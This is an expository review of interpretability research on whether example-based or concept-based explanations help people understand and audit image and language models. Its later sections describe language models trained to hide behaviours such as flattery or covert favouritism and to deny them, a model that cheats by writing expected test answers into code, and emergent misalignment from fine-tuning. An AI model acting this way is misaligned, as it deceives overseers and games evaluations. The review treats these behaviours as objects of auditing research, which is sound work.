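In the larger study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played the card game Blackjack with a model's advice. The model processed a picture of the cards, identified concepts such as the total of the player's hand, and suggested a move. Half the participants had a model that was right 98.9% of the time, and the others had one that the researchers had deliberately made less accurate, at 81.3%. The researchers counted a player's move as correct if it matched a published strategy guide.

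| Model | Advice only | Advice with concepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More accurate | 84.6% | 91.0% |
| Less accurate | 78.1% | 81.4% |

People who saw concepts played better with either model, but the evidence is weak. Each group had about 13 people, and the p-value of 0.042 comes from a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference in only one direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. People who saw concepts also agreed with the model more often, even when it was the less accurate one, so they may have played better partly because they followed advice that was usually good.

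Some groups could also move a slider to change a concept's value and see whether the model's advice changed. Only 23 of the 52 people with sliders used them, and those who did were not significantly more accurate. In the simulation by Koh and colleagues, correcting concept values clearly reduced the model's errors. When real people made the changes, the concept values usually became more accurate, but the model's output mostly didn't. Output did become more accurate for the weaker Blackjack model, which had more mistakes to correct.

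In the smaller study, 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology each judged ten photographs of skin lesions. Seven of them made 93 changes to concept values, and only 14 changed the model's diagnosis. A doctor who considers "plaque" important might change it from absent to present and see no effect because the model gives it little weight. She learns something about the model, but the diagnosis doesn't improve.

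The doctors agreed with the model's first answer on 81.8% of the photographs where they left the concepts alone, and on 65.6% of those where they changed something. The model was correct on 70% of these photographs. Furby and colleagues infer that changing concepts helped the doctors trust the model to the right degree. But the doctors may have changed concepts when they already doubted the answer. All 12 doctors could see and change the concepts, so the study can't show how they would have done without them.

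Correcting concepts may work better if the user knows the true values. Furby and colleagues describe an earlier document recommender whose recommendations became 20% to 47% more accurate after people edited the concepts representing their interests. People usually know what they want to read, but they may not know whether a lesion has a certain texture.

### Why the results differ

The tasks require different kinds of understanding. A person can guess the output for a photograph of a bedroom by matching it to ten other bedrooms, with no idea of what the network looks at. To say whether the network uses colour, she has to separate colour from everything else the images share. Whole images can help with this too, but only if the display includes images that got different outputs. In the grid, people could see blue animals on both sides and weigh how much colour mattered. Ten images from one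 class don't allow this comparison, because everything common in the class looks equally important.

The word "concept" also covers very different displays. The people who looked for biases saw unnamed regions that might belong to either class. The people who predicted scenes saw ordinary words, each with a signed number, and a program added up the numbers. The card players saw a few facts about their hand that they would have needed to know anyway. Unsurprisingly, the people who saw unnamed regions did worst. A sparse autoencoder whose directions nobody has named would give the auditor something like those regions, while a fitted list of bones and joints would give something like the words with signed numbers.

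Participants' expertise matters more for some tasks than for others. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that knowledge of machine learning should make no difference to whether people can spot a sofa. Medical knowledge probably would make a difference if the list of concepts contained signs in a radiograph. A paediatric radiologist could tick "fused growth plate" reliably, while someone without medical training might do no better than chance and could find radiographs of similar hands more useful than any list. None of the comparisons of examples and concepts used experts, so this remains a guess.

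The participants' incentives differed too. Sixt and colleagues chose to ask about single attributes partly because people in their pilot studies judged a network fit for use even when they knew it was biased. An auditor has to make exactly that judgement, and one who scores well at naming attributes might still not reject the network.

### What people say they prefer

Data on preferences are easier to collect than data on performance, and some results seem to favour each kind. Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020), in *How Can I Explain This to You?*, asked people on Mechanical Turk to compare explanation methods for images, text, audio and sensor data. Participants preferred examples in every case except judging the sentiment of a text, where they preferred a method that marks the important words. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite the result for images as a preference for examples over saliency-type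 explanations, which highlight the important parts of an input. That result compares examples with highlighting, so it doesn't settle whether people would choose examples over concepts.

*Help Me Help the AI* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) included both example-based and concept-based explanations. The researchers interviewed 20 users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings, for about an hour each. The participants ranged from beginners to ornithologists, and from people who didn't know the app used AI to people who build AI systems. The researchers showed them three real identifications, two of them wrong, with four kinds of explanation for each: a heatmap over the photograph, similar training photographs, a list of concepts with scores, and prototypes that matched parts of the bird to parts of other photographs.

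The participants found the similar photographs easy to understand but mostly uninformative. They pointed out that the photographs didn't show which features the app had used, and some saw little difference from the sample pictures that Merlin already displays. A few liked comparing the photographs and deciding for themselves whether to trust the answer. One worried that beginners would misjudge birds that differ only in small details.

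The participants were more positive about the concepts, because birders also identify a bird by going through its features. However, several thought concepts such as "long beak" were too general, and suggested terms that birders use, such as "wingbars". One participant had no idea whether a score of 1.7 was good, and four found this kind of explanation overwhelming or unattractive.

Fourteen of the 20 participants named the prototypes as their favourite. Prototypes split the bird into parts, as the concepts do, but show the parts instead of describing them. Since a prototype is a piece of a stored example, this result shouldn't be counted as a preference for concepts over examples. The participants' main objection to the similar photographs was that they showed whole birds. They seem to have wanted help in seeing which part of the bird mattered, and they liked getting it in pictures.

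Their reasons also depended on what they used the app for. Fourteen participants said they would use explanations to get better at identifying birds themselves. A clear lesson about wingbars helps them do that even if the app doesn't use wingbars. An auditor, by contrast, needs to know what the model relies on, such as the tag, even if it teaches her nothing about bones.

The explanations were also mock-ups. Kim and colleagues had no access to Merlin's models, so they designed plausible explanations and told the participants that they weren't real. Participants couldn't have learned from them how Merlin works, and the researchers didn't measure whether the explanations helped anyone predict its answers. Two participants who knew the field asked how faithful such explanations would be, and one of them said that similar photographs would feel like "cheating interpretability" unless the app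 really grouped similar photographs.

People's preferences about the length of explanations are easier to interpret. Ramaswamy and colleagues showed participants how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts matched the network's predictions, and asked which they would choose. The most popular choice was 16 concepts, with 33%, and only 6% chose 64. Methods at the time used hundreds of concepts, so an auditor who wants people to read the list has to shorten it. In doing so, she might cut a rare concept such as a hospital tag.

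### Convincing explanations of wrong predictions

In *HIVE* (2022), Kim, Meister and colleagues studied how people fare with real prototypes. They tested two prototype networks and two heatmap methods, but no concept-based explanations, with 50 people in each study. The prototype networks were ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree and checks at each branch whether the input contains the prototype. All four methods explained classifiers of bird species. The researchers left out the species names so that people would have to judge by the explanations rather than their knowledge of birds.

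In the first task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the second, they saw explanations for four possible predictions and had to choose the correct prediction. The last column covers only images the network classified correctly.

| Method | Right predictions judged correct | Wrong predictions judged correct | Correct choice out of four |
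| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GradCAM (heatmap) | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet (heatmap) | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet (prototypes) | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree (prototypes) | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

With every method, people accepted more than half of the wrong predictions. ProtoTree's explanations hardly helped, since people accepted wrong predictions almost as often as right ones. The result for ProtoPNet is less damning because people may have been undecided about its wrong predictions rather than convinced by them. They accepted 53.6% of them, which can't be distinguished from a coin toss with 50 people and a standard deviation of 35.9 points.

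The researchers call this confirmation bias, a tendency to see evidence as supporting what one already believes. The explanations were not good enough to make people reject wrong predictions, but the study doesn't show how much they contributed to the bias. It had no group without explanations, because a prediction with neither a name nor an explanation would have given people nothing to judge.

One reason may be that the networks' similarity scores didn't match the participants' judgments of what looks alike. Participants rated how similar each prototype was to the matching part of the photograph. Their ratings were almost unrelated to ProtoTree's similarity scores (a correlation of 0.06) and had no significant relationship to ProtoPNet's either.

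The displays were also simpler than the real explanations. A full ProtoPNet explanation has ten prototypes with heatmaps, similarity scores and weights, but the researchers removed most of the technical detail. ProtoTree can take up to ten steps to reach a decision, but participants judged only the last two. An auditor with the complete versions would have more information, but could also misread more of it.

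### Liking and performing

The bird studies give no sign that people make the best use of the kind of explanation they prefer, though the comparison is rough because the participants and displays were different. The Merlin users preferred prototypes and gave heatmaps the most mixed reviews, often complaining that the heatmap just highlighted the bird. In the *HIVE* studies, people who saw GradCAM's heatmaps chose the right prediction 71.2% of the time, well ahead of those who saw explanations from either prototype network. GradCAM lost this advantage when the network was wrong, with 26.4% correct choices compared with 25% for guessing.

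Ratings by the people who do a task are not a much better guide. In the Blackjack study, participants rated the quality of the model's explanations from 0 to 1. With the more accurate model, those who saw concepts gave an average of 0.78, while those who had both concepts and sliders and those who saw no explanation each gave 0.74. Each person saw only one version, so they had nothing to compare it with, and they may have been rating the quality of the advice rather than the explanations.

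In the baseball study, the people who saw neighbours predicted the classifier better than the others but were slightly less confident, at 4.75 against 4.89 on a scale from 1 to 7. They had probably seen enough odd neighbours to realise that the classifier didn't process pictures as they did.

The pattern holds beyond these methods. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 studies in which people used many kinds of explanation. Explanations generally made people feel that they understood a model better, but had mixed effects on measured understanding, such as how well people could predict the model's output.

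After seeing how badly they had done on the task, participants in the *HIVE* studies only slightly lowered their rating of how well they understood the method, from 3.8 to 3.5 out of 5. The researchers then asked participants how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they would use it instead. The average answer was 6.2% for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9% for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars.

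## Can either kind reveal a fault the auditor did not suspect?

In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether either kind of explanation would let an auditor notice a fault she had not been told about. They used networks with planted faults, including the networks trained on tampered hand radiographs. They compared training images ranked by influence functions, concept scores from TCAV, and saliency maps, which are heatmaps that score each pixel's relevance. No later study seems to have run the same test on both examples and concepts, so this is still the main direct evidence.

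### Planting a fault

The planted signals were the hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background. Besides the hand radiographs, the researchers used knee radiographs graded for arthritis and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each faulty network, one signal marked a single class.

To check that a network relied on its signal, they calculated a spurious score. They took images without the signal that the network didn't assign to the marked class j, added the signal, and counted how many moved to class j:

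spurious score = P(prediction with the signal is j | prediction without it is not j)

Suppose the auditor's network puts 160 untagged radiographs in classes other than pre-puberty. If pasting the tag onto them changes 144 of these predictions to pre-puberty, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as faulty if it scored above 0.85, and as normal only if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

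The experiment included no networks between these limits, so every fault was extreme. The failures are more informative than the successes, because a method that misses a signal with a score of 0.9 would probably miss a weaker one too. Biases can be much weaker, like the colour bias in the Peeky and Stretchy study.

### Three ways to compare explanations

Adebayo and colleagues measured how similar explanations were in three situations:

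- Detection of a known signal compares the faulty network's explanation for an image with the signal to an ideal explanation, which cites only the signal. High similarity is good.
- Cause for concern compares the explanations for the faulty and the normal network on an image without the signal. High similarity is bad, because an auditor who doesn't know about the signal would see nothing unusual.
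- False alarm compares the explanations for the two networks on an image with the signal. High similarity is bad here too, because the normal network would look as if it relied on the signal.

For saliency maps, they used a measure of visual similarity on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. The table gives the results for the hand radiographs.

| Saliency method | Known tag | Concern, tag | False alarm, tag | Known blur | Concern, blur | False alarm, blur |
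| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

The heatmaps highlighted a known tag fairly well but hardly picked out the blur. They also highlighted the tag in normal networks that ignored it, so a bright spot on the tag is weak evidence of a fault.

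For the tag, three of the four methods scored below 0.4 on cause for concern, so their heatmaps of untagged hands differed between the two networks. But an auditor normally has only one network, so she couldn't see this difference. Even if she had both, a heatmap of an untagged hand couldn't highlight the tag.

### Concept scores

For TCAV and the ranked training images, the researchers tested statistically whether two sets of scores could come from the same distribution. The TCAV concepts for the hand radiographs were the planted signals and the bones and joints that a radiologist inspects.

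TCAV revealed the network's reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them. It detected reliance on the blur poorly, even when they tested for it. When they tested only for the bones and joints, they found no significant difference between the faulty and normal networks.

The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the scores were the same, but there is good reason to expect them to be similar, because TCAV doesn't measure the size of an effect. The wrist could have the same score in a normal network and in a faulty one that used it only slightly. A method that measured size might at least show that the bones mattered surprisingly little to the faulty network.

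The false-alarm result is hard to interpret. The test didn't distinguish normal networks from faulty ones, which would suggest false alarms by the study's own definition. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that TCAV is less prone to false alarms, because the scores for the normal networks didn't indicate that those networks relied on the planted signals.

### Ranked training images

When the test image had the planted signal, a faulty network's highest-ranked training images included more with that signal than a normal network's did. This happened with all three signals, including the blur. An auditor who already suspected the tag could therefore use the ranking to support her suspicion.

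For test images without the signal, the statistical test didn't distinguish the two kinds of networks. It compared their results on the identical class test, which measures the share of top-ranked images with the same class as the test image. This share doesn't show which feature the images have in common, so the comparison could miss a difference that a person would notice. But the ranking is also unlikely to put tagged hands at the top when the test image shows an untagged hand.

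When the network was faulty and the test image contained the signal, a larger share of the top-ranked images came from the right class. A signal that marks one class makes the network treat images in that class as more alike. Adebayo and colleagues warn that this could create "illusory confidence". An auditor who took same-class neighbours as a sign of a healthy network would prefer the faulty one.

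The researchers calculated influence on simpler linear models trained to copy the networks' outputs. The copies' outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the originals', so the copies may have lost some of the detail in the original networks. For 150 test images, the influence rankings had an average correlation of 0.88 with those from representer points and 0.76 with those from TracIn. Using either of these methods instead of influence functions therefore probably wouldn't have changed the results much.

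### What 200 people concluded

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to assess dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, training images ranked by influence, or only the network's predictions. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the network for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

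| What people saw | Normal network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Faulty network, warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

No group rejected the faulty network without a warning. When warned, only the people who saw TCAV scores rejected it, with a median of 2.

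The ranked training images made people more doubtful of both networks but did not help them tell the two apart. The median rating was 3 for both, compared with 4 for both among people who saw only predictions and got no warning. An auditor who gives every network a 3 will neither strongly approve a bad one nor reject it.

The TCAV result could partly reflect general suspicion, since the people who got a warning also gave the normal network only 3. People who got the same warning but saw only predictions also gave the normal network 3, but they gave the faulty network 4, compared with 2 from those who saw TCAV. If TCAV had only made people more suspicious, it should have lowered both ratings.

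A comparison within the TCAV group is less favourable. The warning lowered the median rating by one point for both networks, and people who received no warning rated the faulty network one point lower than the normal one. So TCAV may have helped people distinguish the networks, while the warning moved the faulty network's rating from neutral to negative. SmoothGrad users also rated the faulty network one point lower, with or without a warning.

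The two comparisons disagree because the people who saw only predictions rated the faulty network above the normal one after a warning. This may be chance, since the study divided 200 people among many conditions, and a median on a five-point scale can move by a whole point if a few people change their answers. TCAV probably helped people who knew what to look for, but we can't tell from the medians how much of the rejection came from the scores and how much from the warning.

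### When each kind misleads

Examples mislead an auditor when they share the fault but also look right for another reason, as the young, tagged hands do. This can only happen if she has chosen a tagged test image. If 2% of her radiographs have a tag and she picks 30 at random, the chance of getting at least one tagged image is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. If her images come from a hospital that doesn't use the tag, she won't see it.

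She is most likely to notice the tag when the network makes a mistake. Suppose it classifies a tagged teenager as pre-puberty and the tool returns young, tagged hands. The teenager's bones don't match theirs, so the tag stands out as what the images share. But if every tagged image in her collection is pre-puberty, she won't see this mistake there. She would have to paste the tag onto a teenager's radiograph herself, and she would do that only if she already suspected the tag.

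Concept-based explanations mislead the auditor when no concept in the vocabulary covers the fault. The risk is greatest with a method that makes its concepts account for the whole prediction. In the example with three training images, a fit using shape alone attributed the tag's effect to the bones, so the explanation was wrong even though it was complete and made medical sense.

She can make this less likely by testing every model for a standard list of artefacts. Mollapour and colleagues mention borders, text marks, logos and camera-specific patterns among the shortcuts that image models may use. Testing for these would have caught the tag even if nobody suspected it in this network. It wouldn't help with an artefact nobody has met before, and TCAV's difficulty with the blur shows that naming a fault isn't always enough to detect it.

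If the auditor has thought of the fault, a concept test at least gives her a score, whereas with examples she still has to spot the pattern herself. An outside auditor also faces the possibility that the model's supplier can influence its explanations.

### Concepts that nobody listed

Discovery methods could avoid the need for a list of concepts. Adebayo and colleagues looked at ACE, an early discovery method from 2019 that cuts images into segments, groups similar segments and tests each group as a concept. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tried and didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

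They take this as a sign that ACE may not find hidden faults. That seems too pessimistic for the tag. If a quarter of 2,000 tagged images each produced a separate tag segment, there would be 500, which could be plenty to form a group. The blur is a more serious problem because no way of cutting up the image will isolate a property of the whole background.

Sparse autoencoders don't depend on segmentation. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that these autoencoders are most useful when the analyst can't name the concept beforehand. They cite an evaluation on 113 text classification tasks, all with concepts the researchers already knew, in which classifiers that used an autoencoder's latents did no better than classifiers that used the language model's own activation vectors. Unlike a classifier for a known concept, an autoencoder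 can produce a list of candidate concepts, and the analyst can then look for the ones that predict the output.

The argument is reasonable, but the successes they describe come from other work, such as finding which concepts predict how many people engage with a headline. Auditing is mostly a use they propose. *BlueGlass* (2025) provides one case of the kind they have in mind. Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on an object detector and looked at the 64 strongest activations for each latent. One latent responded to hands and was linked to detections of things people often hold, such as knives and phones, even when the object was absent or unclear.

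Somebody had to look at the examples and realise that hands were a problem, although nobody had to list "hands" beforehand. This was easier because hands and knives are separate things and the detector's mistakes were visible. The auditor would have no such clue if a latent merged the tag with young bones.

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, try to automate recognising a fault. They use a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to reproduce the calculations inside a network, and whose weights show how strongly one concept feeds into another. They then sort the concepts connected to a class by how much the network relies on each concept and how often it appears with the class.

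| | Often appears with the class | Rarely appears with the class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong weight | Causal | Spurious |
| Weak weight | Not useful for telling classes apart | – |

The researchers show results for two classes. The method flagged graffiti as spurious for "freight car" and bird feeders as spurious for "hummingbird", both faults that earlier research had found. The weights seem to reflect what the networks use. For the image model CLIP, disabling the ten concepts with the strongest weights reduced average accuracy over 50 classes from 60% to 22%, while disabling random concepts did not lower it. The effect was smaller for a model called DINO, whose accuracy fell from 76% to 62%.

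This method's weak point is its rule for calling a concept "spurious". In the tampered training set, the tag appears on every pre-puberty radiograph and strongly affects the score, so the method would label it causal. Chen, Li and Peng reduce this risk by combining images from three datasets. The auditor would likewise need radiographs of young hands from hospitals that don't use the tag. She could collect these without knowing about the tag, which is an advantage over TCAV, but a person would still have to work out what each flagged concept means.

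### Searching over many inputs

An auditor can also examine many images instead of a few. Spectral relevance analysis groups their heatmaps, so that images the network classifies in an unusual way form their own group. With the tampered radiographs, a group of heatmaps with a bright corner might lead the auditor to the tag. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used the technique to sort images by whether they had a shortcut. They found that it worked poorly with complex features and when very few images broke the link between the shortcut and the class. Auditors often face the second problem, because a shortcut is hardest to notice when it has almost no exceptions.

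The search can also start with the data. *UNMASK* (2026), which deals with text classifiers, treats an attribute as suspicious if the probability of a label changes when the attribute is present. By this criterion, the tag would be suspicious if 20% of all radiographs but 100% of the tagged ones were pre-puberty. A fused growth plate would be suspicious too, because useful evidence also predicts the label. The classifier may use only some of these attributes, so *UNMASK* adds a causal test to find which ones it relies on. Someone would still have to judge which of those are legitimate.

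In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues present an AI agent that runs experiments to look for suspicious attributes. The agent looks at the images that score highest for a class, guesses what the model relies on, and generates or edits images to test the guess. After reaching a conclusion, it produces one set of images that should score high and another that should score low. If the scores don't separate as expected, it revises the guess and starts again, for up to ten rounds.

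The researchers tested the agent on 130 models with planted dependencies of 18 types, such as a bird detector's stronger response to birds on a beach. Its descriptions predicted the models' scores better than descriptions from agents that didn't check their conclusions. It did less well with unusual dependencies, such as an apron detector's stronger response to aprons on men. Li and colleagues think the language model behind the agent biases the search toward more typical dependencies. The vocabulary is therefore still limited when hypotheses are generated automatically, though a large model's may be much wider than a single auditor's.

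They also built ten models with two dependencies each. Five models needed both attributes at once, such as a bench that is wooden and on a beach, and the agent found both in four of them. In the other five, either attribute was enough, and the agent found both in only one model, probably because it stopped after finding the first attribute. In an audit, a search could likewise stop at the hospital tag and miss the blur.

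The agent also found dependencies in models that nobody had tampered with. CLIP recognised teachers partly by the classroom around them, and a detector designed for self-driving cars relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians, so it might miss someone crossing elsewhere. But the method needs realistic generated images, which may be hard to produce for radiographs.

### Hidden behaviours in language models

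Recent work on unknown faults has mostly moved to language models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring one country's interests, and to avoid admitting it. An AI investigator then questioned each model, with or without an extra tool, and made ten guesses about the behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

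With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the target model, by using another language model to write many different text openings for the target to continue. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, but for a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, they raised the number of successful runs from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16, because latents about regulation and government led the investigator to ask about those topics. Tools based on varied prompts succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model.

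In another case, the autoencoder surfaced the right evidence but the investigator didn't recognise it. The model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The autoencoder showed latents about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code. An auditor shown a row of tagged hands could similarly notice only the bones and miss the tags. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that surfacing evidence of a behaviour is easier than identifying the behaviour from it.

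Models were also easier to audit when they had learned the planted behaviour from documents describing it than when they had learned it from example conversations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours would help as much with ones that arise naturally.

A different approach is to train the suspect model a little further. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that adjusting a few of its parameters on a fixed set of prompts and answers can bring out a hidden behaviour, even if the auditor does not know what triggers it. This worked in controlled settings, but the researchers have not yet compared it with other auditing methods.

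Researchers who plant faults in a model know which ones a search has missed. Nobody knows how many other faults the object detector had besides the one with hands, or what else CLIP relies on besides classrooms, so those discoveries show that a search can succeed but not how often it fails. An auditor who searches a real model and finds nothing therefore doesn't know how likely her search was to miss a fault.

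## Does combining examples and concepts work better?

Combining examples with concepts makes it clearer what a cited example is meant to show, but there is no good evidence yet that it helps people. Researchers have tried two ways of combining them. One is to find the training examples that gave the model a concept. The other is to score a new input for several concepts and show an example of each.

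### Influence on a concept

*Concept Influence*, from February 2026, replaces the test loss in an influence function with the strength of a concept. Let v be a feature direction, from a linear classifier or a sparse autoencoder, and f(x) the activation vector of a test input x at the same layer. The strength of the concept is c(x) = v · f(x), and the effect of giving training example z more weight is

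effect on c(x) = −∇c(x) · H⁻¹∇L(z)

This is Koh and Liang's formula with ∇c(x) in place of the gradient of the test loss. (The paper leaves out the minus sign.)

The formula would show the auditor which training images made the network respond more strongly to the tag on her radiograph. Tagged hands of any age should rank high and untagged young hands should not, although both could rank high if images were ranked by their effect on the pre-puberty score. But c(x) depends only on the weights up to the chosen layer, so the ranking leaves out how the later layers learned to predict "pre-puberty" from the tag.

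### Similar wording or similar meaning

The researchers designed the method for language models. They argue that influence functions in these models favour training texts with similar wording over those with similar meaning. The loss on a text measures how well the model predicts each of its words, so a training text that makes those words more likely counts as influential, even if it is unrelated to the behaviour being studied.

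In one example, a model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and privacy. The researchers grouped the training texts that influenced this answer by the sparse autoencoder features active in them. With ordinary influence functions, the top groups included legal terms, tax relief and cooking. With a direction for "evil", the top groups included historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

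The wider evidence is mixed. *Concept Influence* cites a 2022 test by Akyürek and colleagues in which BM25, a search formula that matches words, found the training texts behind a fact about as well as influence methods did, or better. This shows that matching words is a good way to find the texts behind facts, but not that influence functions match words. A ranking full of similar wording could also be faithful, because those texts may have made the response more likely. It would still not tell the auditor what they wanted to know, which was where the advice came from.

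The results hardly changed when the researchers averaged over the five most "evil" responses instead of using only the top one, even though averaging should make the wording of any one response matter less. Five may be too few, or wording may matter less than the researchers suggest.

### Scoring data with the direction alone

Calculating a gradient for every training example is slow. *Concept Influence* derives faster scores as follows:

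1. Write both gradients in terms of activation vectors. Let J(x) be the table of how each entry of f(x) changes with each weight. Then ∇c(x) is J(x)ᵀv and ∇L(z) is J(z)ᵀg, where g is the gradient of z's loss with respect to its activation vector.
2. Leave out H⁻¹, as TracIn does. The effect becomes −v · Mg, where M = J(x)J(z)ᵀ describes how far a change in z's activations carries over to x.
3. Leave out M too, as if every change carried over in full. This leaves −v · g.
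4. Replace −g with a difference that is easier to compute. Training pushes the model from the response it would give itself towards the training response, so the score becomes v · (f(training response) − f(own response)). This is called projection difference.
5. Drop the model's own response, which leaves v · f(training response). This is called the vector filter.

The filter is a first-order approximation in that it uses no second derivatives. But step 3 removes the test input, so the score no longer explains any particular prediction. Step 4 makes a plausible substitution without deriving it, so only experiments can show whether the fast scores work.

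Step 5 can change the ranking. Suppose v is (0, 0, 1). For one prompt, the training response has the vector (2, 1, 5) and the model's own response has (2, 1, 4.5). For a second prompt, the training response has (1, 0, 3) and the model's own has (1, 0, 0). The vector filter scores the two examples 5 and 3, so it ranks the first higher, although the model already writes almost the same thing. Projection difference scores them 0.5 and 3, so it ranks the second higher.

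| Method | Time for 1,000 training examples |
| --- | --- |
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds |
| Vector filter | 57 seconds |

The times for the first two methods don't include estimating H⁻¹, so the real gap is larger.

### Removing data and retraining

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. The researchers fine-tuned two language models on four datasets that contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or wrong solutions to maths problems. Half of each dataset had none of these faults. They ranked the training examples, removed the top-ranked ones, retrained the models and had another language model rate the responses for "evil" or sycophancy from 0 to 100.

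For "evil" in Qwen2.5-7B, Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets. The fast scores beat influence functions on opinions and medical advice, but the vector filter sometimes failed completely on the maths mistakes. Maths mistakes have little in common with evil remarks, so the assumption in step 3 probably holds least well there. For sycophancy, projection difference did best on opinions and medical advice. The researchers suggest that the model was already somewhat sycophantic, so what mattered was how much sycophancy each example added.

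They also used OpenAssistant, a real collection of conversations of which about 2–3% are toxic. Training another model on all of the English conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" rating from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction score of 67 and an "evil" rating of 0.8. The vector filter, which needs the least compute, did best, although the "evil" ratings differ by less than two points out of 100.

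In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) tested a similar idea on a fault that nobody had planted. The language model OLMo 2 7B had learned to comply with some harmful requests in a late stage of training, which used 378,341 pairs of responses with one marked as better. For each of 150 prompts that triggered the fault, they subtracted the average activation vector of a harmless response from that of a harmful one, then averaged the differences to get a direction. Adding this direction to the activations of the model from before that stage raised its rate of harmful responses on such prompts from 0% to 29%, so the direction affects the behaviour.

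They then calculated the same kind of difference for each training pair, ranked the pairs by cosine similarity to the direction, removed the highest-ranked ones and repeated that stage of training. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses after retraining. It was 7.63% when no pairs were removed.

| Ranking method | 3,000 pairs removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
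| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 |
| Gradients | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 |
| Direction | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 |
| Toxicity ratings by a language model | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 |

The direction did worst of the three non-random methods when few pairs were removed and best when many were. Ranking all the pairs with it cost about $30, compared with $320 for gradients and $500 for toxicity ratings. The results for random removal differ by up to 1.5 points, which suggests that retraining adds a lot of noise. The direction's lead of 0.75 points over toxicity ratings could therefore be due to chance, but its lead over gradients at 30,000 pairs is less likely to be.

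Removing the cited examples changed the model, which is stronger evidence than checking whether they look relevant. This supports the ranking of large groups of examples, but it doesn't show that any single example was responsible. Xiao and Aranguri also tested only one fault in one family of models.

### Concepts in generated images

In *Concept-TRAK*, Park, Lai and colleagues (2025) apply influence functions to concepts in diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step. To isolate the concept of Pikachu, they compare the noise the model predicts for "pencil drawing of Pikachu" with the noise it predicts for "pencil drawing", so they need no separate classifier. They then estimate which training images contributed to the difference. An ordinary method returned mainly other pencil drawings.

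In one test, they trained a model on red and blue triangles and circles but left out red triangles. In another, they used photographs of faces but left out smiling men with glasses. They then generated images and measured the share of the ten highest-ranked training images that contained the concept in question.

| Method | Shapes, familiar combinations | Shapes, new combination | Faces, familiar combinations | Faces, new combination |
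| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concept-TRAK | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| DAS | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| D-TRAK | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| TRAK | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.60 |

For a red triangle, DAS and D-TRAK returned only blue triangles. They produce one list per image, so they can't produce separate lists for colour and shape. For familiar combinations, DAS did as well as Concept-TRAK or slightly better, since images that resemble the whole picture usually contain the concept too.

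DAS and D-TRAK also matched Concept-TRAK on faces, with all three scoring 1.00, when Park and colleagues averaged their gradients over 256 generated images that shared a concept. Concept-TRAK's advantage therefore seems to lie in explaining one concept in one image, which is what an auditor with a single puzzling output would need.

A method can do well on these scores without using the model, which is also a weakness of the identical class test. Park and colleagues decided against retraining because it takes a lot of computation and a model can still learn a common concept after half the data is removed.

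### Splitting influence by feature and region

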